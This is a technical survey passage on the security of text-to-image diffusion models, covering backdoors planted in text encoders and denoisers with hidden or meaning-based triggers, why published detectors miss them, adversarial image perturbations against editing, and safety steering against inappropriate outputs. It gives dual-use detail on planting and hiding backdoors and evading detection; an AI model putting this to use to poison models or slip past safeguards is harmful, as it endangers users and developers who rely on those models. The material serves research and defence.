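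The backdoor's target can replace the whole prompt, so that a request for boats on a lake produces a picture of a singer, or it can add a single attribute, such as a visual style, and keep the rest. In many of the experiments, the trigger is a letter from another alphabet that looks identical to a Latin one. An attacker could slip it into prompts that people copy from the web or have a prompt-rewriting tool insert it. A filter for foreign letters would catch these triggers, but Struppek and colleagues also used emojis and ordinary words.

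Planting one backdoor in the encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 took about 100 seconds. An encoder with 32 backdoors still produced the target content reliably, and its accuracy at matching photographs with labels fell only slightly. The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, in which case the attacker had to insert the trigger more than once. It also failed to apply attributes to some subjects with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities.

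The same procedure can serve as a safety measure. Struppek and colleagues used words associated with nudity as triggers and an empty text as the target, so that the encoder ignored those words. A prompt about taking a shower could still produce nude images, because it implies nudity without using any of the trigger words.

### Damage without the trigger

Struppek and colleagues judged normal behaviour by averages over thousands of general captions. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) argue that such averages hide damage close to the attacker's target. If the target is black-and-white photography, for example, the model could fail at most requests for it without changing the average much, because hardly any general captions mention it.

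To test this, they planted a backdoor by the same method with black-and-white style as its target. They then wrote 120 prompts that asked for this style in various words, without the trigger, and 120 matching prompts that asked for a plain photograph or image. For each prompt x they computed

drift = 1 − cos(f(x), f*(x))

where f and f* are the vectors from the clean and the backdoored encoder. Average drift was 9.43 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the others. With a blurry style as the target the ratio was 3.17, and with dogs as the target it was 1.50.

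The drift was visible in the pictures. When Chen and Zhu asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat, the clean model drew one, but the backdoored model drew a cat in colour. A separate CLIP model scored how well the pictures matched their prompts, and the score fell significantly more for black-and-white prompts than for the controls (p < 0.001). The dog backdoor showed no significant difference (p = 0.83). The evidence of visible harm to ordinary users is therefore good for styles but weak for objects.

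Chen and Zhu explain the pattern with a local approximation. If D(x) is the shift f*(x) − f(x), then for a prompt that differs from the target x₀ by a small amount h,

D(x₀ + h) ≈ D(x₀) + J·h

where the matrix J describes how quickly the shift changes as the wording changes. Training keeps D(x₀) small, because the triggered prompts are supposed to land on the target's original position. It puts much less pressure on the prompts around the target, so J can become large there, and small changes in wording then cause large changes in the vectors. Measurements around the style targets agree with this. The shifts varied more from one prompt to the next than they did for control prompts, and mostly along a few directions.

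How the backdoor is planted also matters. When the researchers trained only the vector for one new word and froze the rest of the encoder, most prompts without that word were hardly affected.

### Models with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion v1 has one text encoder, but Stable Diffusion 3 has three: two CLIP encoders of different sizes and T5-XXL, a much larger language model. The three encoders together have about 5.6 billion parameters (trainable numbers). An attacker who tampers with only one has to overcome the influence of the other two, which still encode the original prompt.

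In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Struppek and colleagues to every combination of the three encoders. They also tried a version that uses fewer resources by freezing the encoders and training small add-on matrices called low-rank adapters. The table gives the smallest combination that did about as well as altering all three.

| What the trigger changes | Encoders altered | Success, full fine-tuning | Success, adapters |
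|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt | All three | 97.8% | 99% |
| One object | The larger CLIP | 100% | 99% |
| The style | Both CLIPs | 99.6% | 100% |
| An action | Both CLIPs | 76% | 77% |

The adapters contain at most 0.2% as many parameters as the three encoders, so the size of newer encoders offers little protection. Having several encoders does make it harder to replace the whole prompt. Altering both CLIP encoders worked only 70% of the time, and reliable success required altering T5-XXL as well. But tampering with a single CLIP encoder is enough to swap one object, and developers reuse these encoders in many models.

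Chen and colleagues tested the prompt and style attacks on only 50 captions, so the differences of one or two points between the last two columns mean little. Success with actions was lower by a wider margin, and altering all three encoders didn't raise it, which suggests that the denoiser plays a large part in determining how two figures interact.

### Triggers that are meanings

A defender can search for a trigger made of a particular character or word. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead use a scene as the trigger, defined by a specific combination of subject, action, object and place. Any sentence that describes the scene sets off the backdoor, whatever its wording.

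Their attack, SemBD, edits the matrices in the denoiser that produce the keys and values for cross-attention. If W is one of the clean matrices and W* its edited version, the attacker minimises

‖W*·c(trigger) − W·c(target)‖² + λ·‖W*·c(part) − W·c(part)‖²

where c gives the text encoder's vectors. The first term makes descriptions of the trigger scene look to the denoiser like the target prompt. The second covers fragments of those descriptions and keeps the model's response to an incomplete scene normal. The attack generalises to new wordings because sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors, and multiplying similar vectors by the same matrix gives similar results.

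The researchers trained on 11 wordings of a scene and tested on 100 new ones written by GPT-5, all of which set off the backdoor. Adding the second term reduced the share of incomplete descriptions that also set it off from 78% to 3% in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and from 81% to 6% in SDXL.

Those averages cover fragments of many lengths, and nearly complete ones are more likely to set off the backdoor. In SDXL, sentences missing only the subject set it off 37.8% of the time, and sentences missing only the place did so 30% of the time. A user could therefore set off the backdoor by accident, but only with a prompt close to the chosen scene, since unrelated prompts never did so.

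### Backdoors that travel through generated images

Companies sometimes generate pictures to make up for a shortage of training data. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, show how a tampered diffusion model can pass a backdoor on to a classifier that trains on its pictures. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the training images of one class, such as golf balls, and trains the diffusion model on them with the ordinary objective.
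2. The victim asks the model for pictures of each class by name. The golf balls look normal and have the right label, but they carry the pattern.
3. The victim trains a classifier on a mixture of real and generated pictures. The classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a golf ball, and afterwards labels any photograph with the pattern as one.

As with the attacked digits, the diffusion model learns the pattern as part of the class's appearance. This pattern is the trigger for the classifier, so the victim never types a trigger into the diffusion model.

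Lu and colleagues first trained diffusion models from scratch on CIFAR-10. When the attacker used a simple pattern, the finished classifier mislabelled 99.6% of the marked test photographs, compared with 96.8% when the attacker poisoned the classifier's data directly. Finer patterns survived less well. The success rate of COMBAT, an existing attack that computes a detailed pattern for each image, fell from 97.7% to 75.0%. The classifier's accuracy on clean photographs rose from 93.8% to over 94%, so the victim would have seen the generated pictures as a benefit.

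Training a large image model from scratch is expensive, so a real attacker would more likely fine-tune an existing one. When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 directly on images marked with COMBAT patterns, the attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time. They give three reasons. The model's earlier training on a huge dataset makes it less able to learn new fine detail. The image encoder discards much of the pattern's detail. The denoiser tends to produce smooth pictures, so it removes a faint pattern as noise over many steps.

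They then made three changes. They designed a single pattern for the whole class that survives blurring, which imitates the loss in the image encoder. They added terms to the objective that force the model to treat marked and unmarked images differently. And they included a term that preserves the ordinary appearance of the other classes. Leaving out one change at a time shows how much each contributes:

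| Changes used | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 79.2 |
| All except the new pattern | 26.4% | 25.6 |
| All except the separation terms | 38.7% | 24.9 |
| All except protection of other classes | 0.2% | 73.5 |
| All three | 46.5% | 24.8 |

Protecting the other classes made by far the largest difference, although it addresses none of the three reasons. Without this protection, the pattern appeared in pictures of every class, so a classifier couldn't use it to learn to recognise any one of them. The 2.5% is therefore poor evidence that the compressed code alone blocks the attack. The simple pattern did better, at 63.7% after fine-tuning.

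For both fine-tuning results, the researchers made the patterns on the test photographs stronger than those in the training images, about two and a half times as strong for the redesigned COMBAT pattern. The figures would probably be lower with patterns of equal strength.

### Detecting backdoors

Detection methods for image generators mostly try to flag incoming prompts that contain a trigger. Chen and colleagues tested three such methods from 2024 and 2025 against their SemBD attack and six others.

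T2IShield flags prompts whose words all have similar cross-attention patterns, because a trigger word often dominates the picture so strongly that the patterns become alike. One version examines the patterns of a single prompt, and the other compares them with a wider distribution. UFID makes small changes to the prompt and measures how much the pictures vary, because a backdoor tends to return the same picture despite these changes. NaviT2I measures how much each word changes the activity inside the denoiser in the first few steps, when a trigger word should stand out.

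The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each method flagged for five of the seven attacks. The first row gives each method's false alarm rate on an untampered model. EvilEdit, an earlier attack, also edits the denoiser's cross-attention matrices but uses fixed words as triggers, while IBA uses a sentence structure.

| Attack | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield, single prompt | T2IShield, distribution |
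|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 9.8% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.0% | 85.8% | 96.7% | 68.5% |
| Struppek and colleagues | 68.6% | 67.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| EvilEdit | 22.2% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% |
| IBA | 83.0% | 25.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| SemBD | 12.0% | 20.1% | 25.8% | 2.0% |

All the methods work fairly well against the two oldest attacks in the table. But NaviT2I and UFID flag prompts with SemBD's trigger barely more often than harmless ones. NaviT2I looks for a word that stands out, while SemBD's trigger is the meaning of the whole sentence. However, NaviT2I also misses most of EvilEdit's triggered prompts, even though that trigger is a fixed word, so SemBD may be hard to detect partly because it, like EvilEdit, edits only the cross-attention matrices.

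T2IShield performs poorly against SemBD because SemBD's target is normally a scene with several objects, which spreads the attention out. With a single object as the target, the two versions of T2IShield caught 100% and 98% of triggered prompts. An attacker can therefore evade T2IShield, but has less freedom in choosing the target image.

False alarms limit the usefulness of even the best detection results. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger for VillanDiffusion, and that NaviT2I flags harmless prompts as often as it does on an untampered model. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would almost certainly flag the one with the trigger, along with about 97 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flagged prompts would contain the trigger. That may be acceptable for choosing which prompts to examine further, but a service that refused every flagged prompt would reject about a tenth of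 all requests.

These methods do not suit the Data-Chain Backdoor, because no prompt to the diffusion model contains a trigger. A defender would have to inspect the generated pictures or the finished classifier. Lu and colleagues tried two established defences on the classifier. The first prunes neurons that are inactive on clean images. No amount of pruning stopped the attack while keeping the classifier accurate. The second, Neural Cleanse, searches for a suspiciously small pattern that pushes every image into one class. It did not flag the backdoored classifiers.

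### Removing backdoors

Chou and colleagues found by accident that clipping every pixel to the range −1 to 1 after each denoising step stopped the BadDiffusion backdoor and left normal images about as good as before. In their later work on VillanDiffusion, clipping failed with most of the faster samplers. The backdoor usually survived, and the quality of normal images fell. They also tried to expose BadDiffusion by perturbing the model's weights until the hidden target appeared, but a small change in how they ran the search could make it fail.

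SemBD also succeeded more than 90% of the time after its developers fine-tuned the model on clean images. Pruning 30% of the weights left its success rate at 97%. Pruning half of them removed the backdoor but raised FID from 23.8 to 47.5.

T2IShield proposes the more precise approach of finding the trigger and editing the model so that it treats the trigger like an empty prompt. Chen and Zhu argue that this leaves the drift around the target in place, because the edit changes the response to the trigger and hardly affects prompts without it. They infer this from how the edit works and did not measure drift in a repaired encoder. They suggest realigning the encoder with a clean copy over a wide range of prompts, but a user who has a clean copy could use that instead.

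## The four spaces called latent, and which of them is fragile

The attacks described so far alter the model itself. An attacker who has only a clean, finished model can still alter the numbers that pass through it, which papers often call attacking the model's "latent space". That name refers to four different sets of numbers. An attacker who has the weights can set all four directly, while anyone else has to work through a prompt or an image.

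| Space | What it contains | Access without the weights | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial noise | The random array from which generation starts | Only by asking for another random draw | A different picture for the same prompt |
| Compressed code | The small grid that the image encoder makes from a picture | Through a photograph supplied for editing | A different starting picture for the edit |
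| Internal features | The results that the denoiser's layers compute at each step | Through a photograph or a prompt | A different noise prediction |
| Text vectors | The numbers that represent the prompt | Through the wording of the prompt | Different content or style |

In Stable Diffusion, the initial noise and the compressed code are easy to confuse because both are 64×64×4 grids and denoising turns one into the other. *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues) uses "latent variables" to mean every noisy image between the start and the finish. In that sense, even a model that works directly on pixels has latents, although it has no compressed code.

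Someone who has the model's weights can give it any text vector, whereas a prompt can produce only the vectors that the text encoder assigns to some string of words. Textual inversion, for example, takes several pictures of a concept and searches for a "pseudo-word", a vector that can stand in for a word in a prompt and makes the model draw that concept.

### Sensitivity to the initial noise

Yu and colleagues report that shifting the mean of the initial noise by 10% makes a model produce a blank image without textures. The mean is normally zero, so 10% presumably means a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Because random values largely cancel out, the mean of 16,384 of them has a standard deviation of only 1/128, or about 0.008. A mean of 0.1 is therefore more than twelve standard deviations from zero, and ordinary sampling would never produce it.

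They also show mathematically why an early error matters so much. If a noisy value is too high by ξ at some timestep and the denoiser's prediction stays the same, the implied clean value is too high by ξ/√a. In the earlier example, where a is 0.64, a shift of 0.1 raises the clean value by 0.125. At the start of generation on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, √a is about 0.006, so the same shift would raise the clean value by about 16, although pixel values run only from −1 to 1. In practice the prediction changes too, so the formula doesn't give the actual error in the final image.

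A user who can edit the initial noise already controls the sampler and has little reason to degrade their own images. The finding matters more for attacks that use doctored photographs, because these can also push the denoiser's predictions off centre.

### Adversarial perturbation of a photograph

Research on image classifiers supplies the basic method. To make a classifier f read a picture x as some false label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

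minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ limit for every colour value i

where ℓ is the classifier's error with respect to the false label. The limit keeps the change hard to see. A common choice is 16/255, which means that no colour value may move by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 230 has to stay between 214 and 246.

The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent:

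1. Work out for every colour value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the error.
2. Move every value by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the error.
3. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit.
4. Repeat until the error stops falling or the time runs out.

The perturbation changes hundreds of thousands of pixels slightly, in a coordinated way. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because the effects of its changes mostly cancel out. Computing the perturbation requires gradients, so whoever makes it needs the weights of the target model or a similar one, but not access to the program later used to edit the photograph.

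An image editor has no label to get wrong, so the attacker has to choose something else to disturb. In their tool PhotoGuard, Salman and colleagues tried two choices. The encoder attack minimises

‖Enc(x + δ) − z_target‖²

where Enc is the image encoder and z_target is the code of some other picture, such as a plain grey one. The diffusion attack minimises

‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖²

where f now stands for the whole editing process, from encoder to decoder, and x_target is the picture that the attacker wants to come out.

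The two attacks differ in whether they disrupt the prompt's influence on the edited image. Salman and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding. After the encoder attack, the result had visible flaws, but the men still wore wedding suits, because the attack had destroyed the information from the photograph without affecting the prompt's influence. The diffusion attack removed the suits too, because its optimisation had taken that influence into account.

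The diffusion attack needs much more computation. Computing its gradient means working backwards through every denoising step, which ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so the researchers went back through only a few steps. This shortened version still beat the encoder attack on FID, as reported earlier. The researchers also compared edits of protected photographs with edits of the unprotected originals using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which 1 means identical. The average score was 0.75 when the protection was random noise, 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the diffusion attack. These averages cover 60 edits, and scores varied by about 0.1 from picture to picture, so the diffusion attack won't do better on every photograph.

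The researchers searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the original photograph, then used the same seed on the protected version. This isolates the effect of the perturbation. But someone who wants to misuse a photograph can try many seeds and keep the best result, and the experiment doesn't measure how often one of them would succeed.

Yu and colleagues studied which timesteps an altered picture damages most during inpainting with a latent diffusion model, which receives the picture as a guide at every step. By their formula, an error at a noisier timestep grows more by the time the final image is produced. But an attack also changes the denoiser's noise prediction less at noisier timesteps. The change falls roughly linearly as the noise increases, and at the noisiest timestep it is about a fifth of what it is at the cleanest. A perturbation computed for one timestep works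 best at neighbouring ones. Concentrating on the timesteps with the best balance of these effects gave a stronger attack than choosing timesteps at random.

Most of this work aims to protect pictures, and *Latent Diffusion Shield* gives PhotoGuard and Glaze as examples. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that cropping, rotating or filtering a photograph may remove the protection, and that it may not work on future models. To address the second problem, they propose that developers give each new model a benevolent backdoor by training it to respond to the old perturbations. Developers would have to cooperate, and anyone who wanted to edit protected photographs could choose a model without the backdoor.

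### The encoder or the denoiser

PhotoGuard shows that attacking the encoder is enough to spoil an edit. It doesn't show that the encoder is the weakest part. In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023), Zhang, Xu and colleagues attacked eight parts of Stable Diffusion v1.5 one at a time. For each part m they looked for a small change to the picture that maximises

‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖

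so that the part's output moves as far as possible from its normal value, in any direction. They then measured how well the edited pictures matched their prompts, using a CLIP score on which lower values mean more damage. The table gives some of the results for two kinds of editing: image variation, which redraws the whole picture, and inpainting, which keeps the main object and redraws the rest.

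| Part attacked | CLIP score, image variation | CLIP score, inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean picture) | 34.74 | 34.40 |
| None (random noise added) | 34.18 | 34.31 |
| Image encoder | 33.82 | 33.04 |
| Denoiser, ResNet layers | 29.89 | 33.44 |
| Denoiser, cross-attention | 34.48 | 33.50 |
| Decoder | 34.14 | 34.17 |

The ResNet layers, which process the image features inside the denoiser, were by far the most vulnerable part in image variation. In inpainting, attacking the encoder did slightly more damage by this measure than attacking the ResNet layers. Attacking the cross-attention layers harmed image variation less than random noise did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt dominates the cross-attention layers, so a change to the picture affects them little.

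The damage carried over from older models to newer ones but hardly at all in the other direction. Pictures computed against the denoiser of version 1.5 lowered the score of version 2.1 from 32.03 to 28.48. Pictures computed against version 2.1 lowered the score of version 1.5 only to 33.94, about as much as random noise did. Randomly resizing and padding the picture before editing undid most of the strongest attack's effect, raising the score from 29.89 to 33.84.

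These results seem to put the weakness in the denoiser, but the experiment can't separate the denoiser's weakness from the encoder's. In a latent diffusion model, a change to the photograph reaches the ResNet layers only through the encoder, so an attack on those layers can also exploit any weakness in the encoder. The encoder attack was also less targeted than PhotoGuard's. It pushed the code away from its normal value in whatever direction was easiest, and a large change in the code doesn't necessarily ruin the picture.

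### Models without an encoder

A cleaner test is to attack models that have no image encoder. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, ran the same kind of attack on latent diffusion models and on models that denoise pixels directly. They used the objective of AdvDM, an earlier protection method, which changes the photograph to make the denoiser's own squared error as large as possible:

maximise the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(√a·Enc(x + δ) + √(1−a)·ε, t)‖²

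For a pixel model, x + δ replaces Enc(x + δ). The table shows how much the FID of the edited pictures rose at three limits on the size of δ. A larger rise means a more successful attack.

| Model | Works on | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Codes | +70 | +134 | +181 |
| DiT | Codes | +36 | +55 | +89 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 0 | +1 | +1 |
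| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | Pixels | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixels | +2 | −3 | +1 |

The models differ in more than their encoders, but some of the other explanations fit the results poorly. DiT and Guided Diffusion both learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so training data doesn't explain the gap between +89 and +1. DiT's denoiser is a transformer and Stable Diffusion's is a U-Net, yet both models broke. Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's attack on the whole diffusion process and a stronger targeted attack, and neither succeeded against pixel models.

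One explanation for the fragility of latent diffusion models is that the encoder magnifies small changes to the image. The change in the latent code can be up to ten times as large as the change in the pixels. A pixel model receives the perturbation at its original size, mixed with much stronger random noise that the denoiser has learned to remove.

On the scale from −1 to 1, a limit of 16/255 allows a change of about 0.125. In a pixel model, at a timestep where a is 0.64, the noising equation shrinks this change to 0.1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. If an encoder first makes the change ten times as large, the denoiser receives a shift of 1.0 under the same noise. This rough comparison can't be the whole explanation, because a pixel model could still detect a pattern spread over thousands of pixels, even when the noise at each pixel is stronger than the pattern.

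The finding means that a pixel model can remove the protection people add to their pictures. It adds a little noise to the picture and then removes it, which takes the perturbation away too. Xue and Chen measured edits made with Stable Diffusion before and after such cleaning. Unprotected pictures gave an FID of 166, pictures protected with AdvDM 297, and protected pictures cleaned with DeepFloyd IF 161. Cleaning with a latent diffusion model left the score at 300, because the perturbation disrupted the cleaner as well. Ordinary image-to-image generators have since become able to remove such protections too, as noted in the discussion of Nightshade.

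### Attacks on pixel models

In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024) replied with an attack designed for pixel models. It differs in three ways from the attacks that Xue and Chen tested. It tries to push the features in the middle of the denoiser's U-Net as far as possible from those of the clean picture. It limits how much the picture's features in a classifier can change, with no cap on the change to individual pixels. Its refined version searches among the codes of a separate image encoder and decoder, so that every candidate decodes to a natural-looking picture.

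They tested the attack on three small models that each generate one kind of picture, using 30 pictures per model. The table gives the CLIP similarity between edits of the altered picture and edits of the original. A score of 1 would mean the attack had no effect.

| Kind of picture | Earlier attack (Diff-Protect) | New attack | New attack, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
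| Cats | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The unrefined attack clearly disturbs the edits, but it also changes the pictures. The altered faces had an SSIM of only 0.56 with the originals, which is poor for a protection meant to be invisible. The refined attack raised this to 0.81 but lost much of its effect, and on cats it was barely stronger than the earlier attack. On DeepFloyd IF, the one large text-guided model in the tests, the refined attack left a similarity of 0.86. The earlier attack lowered the similarity to 0.79, but only by badly damaging the picture it was meant to protect.

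Both papers can be right, because they set different limits on how the image may be changed. In their presentation of the work, Shih and colleagues conclude that pixel models resist small changes to individual pixels but are vulnerable to larger changes that a viewer tolerates. This also answers part of the question that the experiment on Stable Diffusion left open. Pixel models have no encoder, so the denoiser's internal features must have a weakness of their own. But exploiting it takes a more visible change, and there is little evidence that it extends to large models. The claim that diffusion itself is fragile therefore holds only in a weak form, while there is strong evidence that the image encoders of latent diffusion models are fragile.

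### Training the denoiser to resist

The usual defence for classifiers is adversarial training, which adds perturbed pictures to the training data and teaches the classifier to give them the same label as the clean ones. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025) argue in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* that the same rule is wrong for a denoiser. A denoiser estimates what to remove from its input, so its output has to change when the input changes.

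The worked example from the first section shows why. The noisy value was 0.94 and the predicted noise 0.5, which gave a clean value of 0.8. Suppose a perturbation raises the input by 0.06, to 1.00. If the denoiser has learned to predict the same noise as before, the clean value becomes (1.00 − 0.6·0.5)/0.8 = 0.875, an error of 0.075, which is larger than the perturbation. If the predicted noise instead rises by 0.06/0.6 = 0.1, the clean value is (1.00 − 0.6·0.6)/0.8 = 0.8 again. Briglia and colleagues call it equivariance when the prediction shifts with the input in this way. In their tests on simple three-dimensional data, a model trained to keep its predictions unchanged diverged, whereas the equivariant version ended up closer to the true data.

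They report strong performance on CIFAR-10 and on collections of faces and bedrooms, under heavy noise, corrupted data and repeated adversarial attacks. They also present the method as a way to prevent memorisation. However, the smoother denoising reduces the variety of what the model generates.

This defence doesn't address PhotoGuard's encoder attack. The image encoder stays frozen while the denoiser trains, so it remains as vulnerable as before. When the attack makes the encoder turn a photograph into the code of a grey picture, the denoiser receives an ordinary code with no error to correct, and it correctly edits a grey picture. Stopping the attack would require a more robust encoder, or a check that the decoded code still resembles the photograph.

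### Reaching an image does not show that the model stored it

Latent space is said to be fragile, and also to contain the training images, which someone could extract by finding the right points. A point that produces a training image is weak evidence that the space contains that image, because a search can find such a point for almost any picture.

The survey *Image Inversion* (2025) defines inversion as finding a latent code z* for which the model's output F(z*) is as close as possible to a given image x. For a diffusion model, this usually means finding the initial noise that leads to x. People use inversion to edit real photographs by recovering the noise and then running the model again with a different prompt.

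The calculation runs a deterministic sampler backwards. At each step, the program has the cleaner image but needs the denoiser's prediction for the noisier one, which it doesn't have yet. It estimates the noisier image, runs the denoiser on it, uses the prediction to improve the estimate, and repeats. *Teleportraits* (2025), a paper on inserting people into scenes, reports that two such rounds per timestep were enough to reconstruct the input images with high fidelity.

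Such a system has to work on whatever scene and portrait the user supplies, including new photographs that can't have been in the training data. Inversion encodes the user's picture in the noise array, and the model turns that array back into the picture, so the model doesn't need to have stored it. In a pixel model, the noise array has exactly as many numbers as the picture, which gives it ample room for this information. Similarly, an image viewer can reconstruct a photograph from a compressed file without having stored the photograph beforehand.

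The definition of extraction that Nasr and colleagues use rules out this mistake. An image x counts as extractable from a model f_θ only if there is an efficient algorithm A, which does not receive x as input, such that

x̂ = A(f_θ) and ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ

Here ℓ is a distance between images, and δ is now the largest distance at which two images count as the same. Inversion starts from x, so it fails the condition on A no matter how good the copy is.

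Inversion can still provide evidence if the researcher checks how ordinary the recovered noise is. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) does this for models whose developers had tried to erase a concept, such as nudity. It measures how far the noise recovered from pictures of the erased concept is from random noise, then divides that distance by the corresponding distance for a reference set of other pictures. A high ratio means that the model produces pictures of the concept only from unusual starting noise, which suggests more thorough erasure. If the ratio is low, random sampling could plausibly produce them.

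Even an ordinary starting point doesn't prove that a particular picture was in the training data, because a model that has learned what faces look like can also generate new faces from ordinary noise. The researcher would have to show that training images are easier to reach, or that the model reproduces them more exactly, than similar images that were not in the training data.

A close copy is also much harder to explain without memorisation when the latent is small. A full noise array can carry nearly everything about a picture, but a single pseudo-word is a vector with far fewer numbers. If a model closely reproduced a complicated photograph from that vector and freshly drawn noise, most of the detail would have to come from the weights. The test with unseen images would still be necessary.

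## How harmful outputs can be reached at inference

Some researchers and critics worry less about what a model has stored than about what it can be made to draw. Their argument is that some inputs to a finished model lead to sexual, violent or otherwise forbidden pictures, and that safeguards block only some of those inputs. It rests on four premises:

1. The training data contain harmful material.
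2. A model trained on that material can generate more of it.
3. Safeguards screen prompts or pictures, or suppress a concept, without removing the ability.
4. A user can reach inputs that the safeguards miss.

The fragility of image encoders is weak evidence for any of these, because a perturbation that spoils an edit usually produces a flawed picture rather than a forbidden one. The evidence has to come from the training data and from tests of safeguards.

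### Harmful material in the training data

The developers of the early Stable Diffusion models began with an English-language part of LAION-5B that holds 2.32 billion captioned images. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023), LAION's creators had labelled the images they suspected of being inappropriate but left them in, and Stable Diffusion's developers kept them too.

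To see whether this material affected the output, Schramowski and colleagues took a short, neutral phrase containing the name of a country and searched the dataset for the closest images. Averaged over 50 countries, 22% of the matches showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was 90%. They then used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures per country from the same phrase. About 35% of the pictures showed nudity overall, and more than 75% did for Japan. The phrase didn't mention nudity, so the model had probably learned the association from its data. This supports the second premise and also means that a harmful picture can appear without an attacker.

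### Safe Latent Diffusion

The same researchers built a test set called I2P (inappropriate image prompts). They searched Lexica, a website that collects users' prompts and the resulting pictures, for 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They took up to 250 prompts per keyword and had 4,703 left after removing duplicates.

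Lexica matches a search term to pictures, so the prompts behind those pictures can look harmless. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, and its scores correlated weakly (0.22) with how often a prompt led to inappropriate pictures. A filter for offensive words would therefore miss most of the prompts that produce such pictures.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images for each prompt. An image counted as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it, one for nudity and the other for a wide range of inappropriate content. They flagged 39% of the images overall, with rates ranging from 34% for both harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. The rate for everyday prompts would be lower, because the researchers had looked for prompts likely to produce inappropriate images.

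Their remedy, Safe Latent Diffusion, changes how the prompt steers the denoiser. Ordinarily, the denoiser makes one noise prediction with the prompt p and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(z) + s·(ε(z, p) − ε(z))

where z is the noisy code and s sets the strength. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a prediction for a text S that lists unwanted subjects, and steers away from it:

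ε̄ = ε(z) + s·(ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ), with γ = μ·(ε(z, S) − ε(z))

The factor μ has its own value for each number in the code. It is 0 wherever ε(z, p) − ε(z, S) reaches a small threshold. Elsewhere it is the size of that difference multiplied by a large constant, up to a limit of 1. (The published formula has "max" where the accompanying text describes a limit.)

Suppose the denoiser predicts 0.50 without any text, 0.60 with the prompt and 0.61 with the unwanted list, and s is 7.5. Ordinary steering gives 0.50 + 7.5·0.10 = 1.25. With a threshold of 0.01 and a constant of 1,000, μ reaches its limit of 1, so γ is 0.11 and the result is 0.50 + 7.5·(0.10 − 0.11) = 0.425, which slightly more than cancels the prompt's influence on this number. If the prediction for the unwanted list were 0.45 instead, it would differ from the prediction for the prompt by 0.15, which exceeds the threshold, and the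 result would stay at 1.25.

The weaker settings make no corrections in the first steps, which preserves the picture's overall composition. All but the weakest also use momentum, which strengthens corrections that keep the same direction. The table shows the share of flagged pictures on I2P, and FID on ordinary captions as a measure of lost quality.

| Setting | Pictures flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|
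| No steering | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

A negative prompt, an existing feature that replaces the empty prompt with text describing unwanted content, lowered the rate to 18%. The new method therefore did clearly better only at its two strongest settings, although it gives finer control over how much of the picture changes.

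Schramowski and colleagues put the classifiers' false alarm rate at roughly 9%, so most of the pictures flagged at the maximum setting may have been harmless. The rate measured without steering also includes false alarms. If the classifiers caught every inappropriate picture and wrongly flagged 9% of the others, the true rate was about 33%.

### Newer models and safeguards

In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 4,703 prompts on four later models, again with ten pictures each.

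| Model | Pictures flagged | Prompts with at least one flagged picture |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 41.7% | 75.7% |
| PixArt | 42.6% | 66.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.7% | 77.8% |

Three of the four scored slightly worse than Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison is rough, because small changes in a detector's settings can shift these scores, but it doesn't suggest that newer models are generally safer.

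Xue and colleagues also adapted four older safeguards to FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. One of these, SAFREE, lowered the rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 36.8% but raised it on FLUX.1 from 24.7% to 30.1%. The other three lowered FLUX.1's rate by less than four percentage points. The researchers' own method, which adjusts activity inside the denoiser, lowered the rate to 11.5% on FLUX.1 and 25.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. However, it had the advantage of a few examples from the sexual category, which the researchers withheld from at least three of the older methods.

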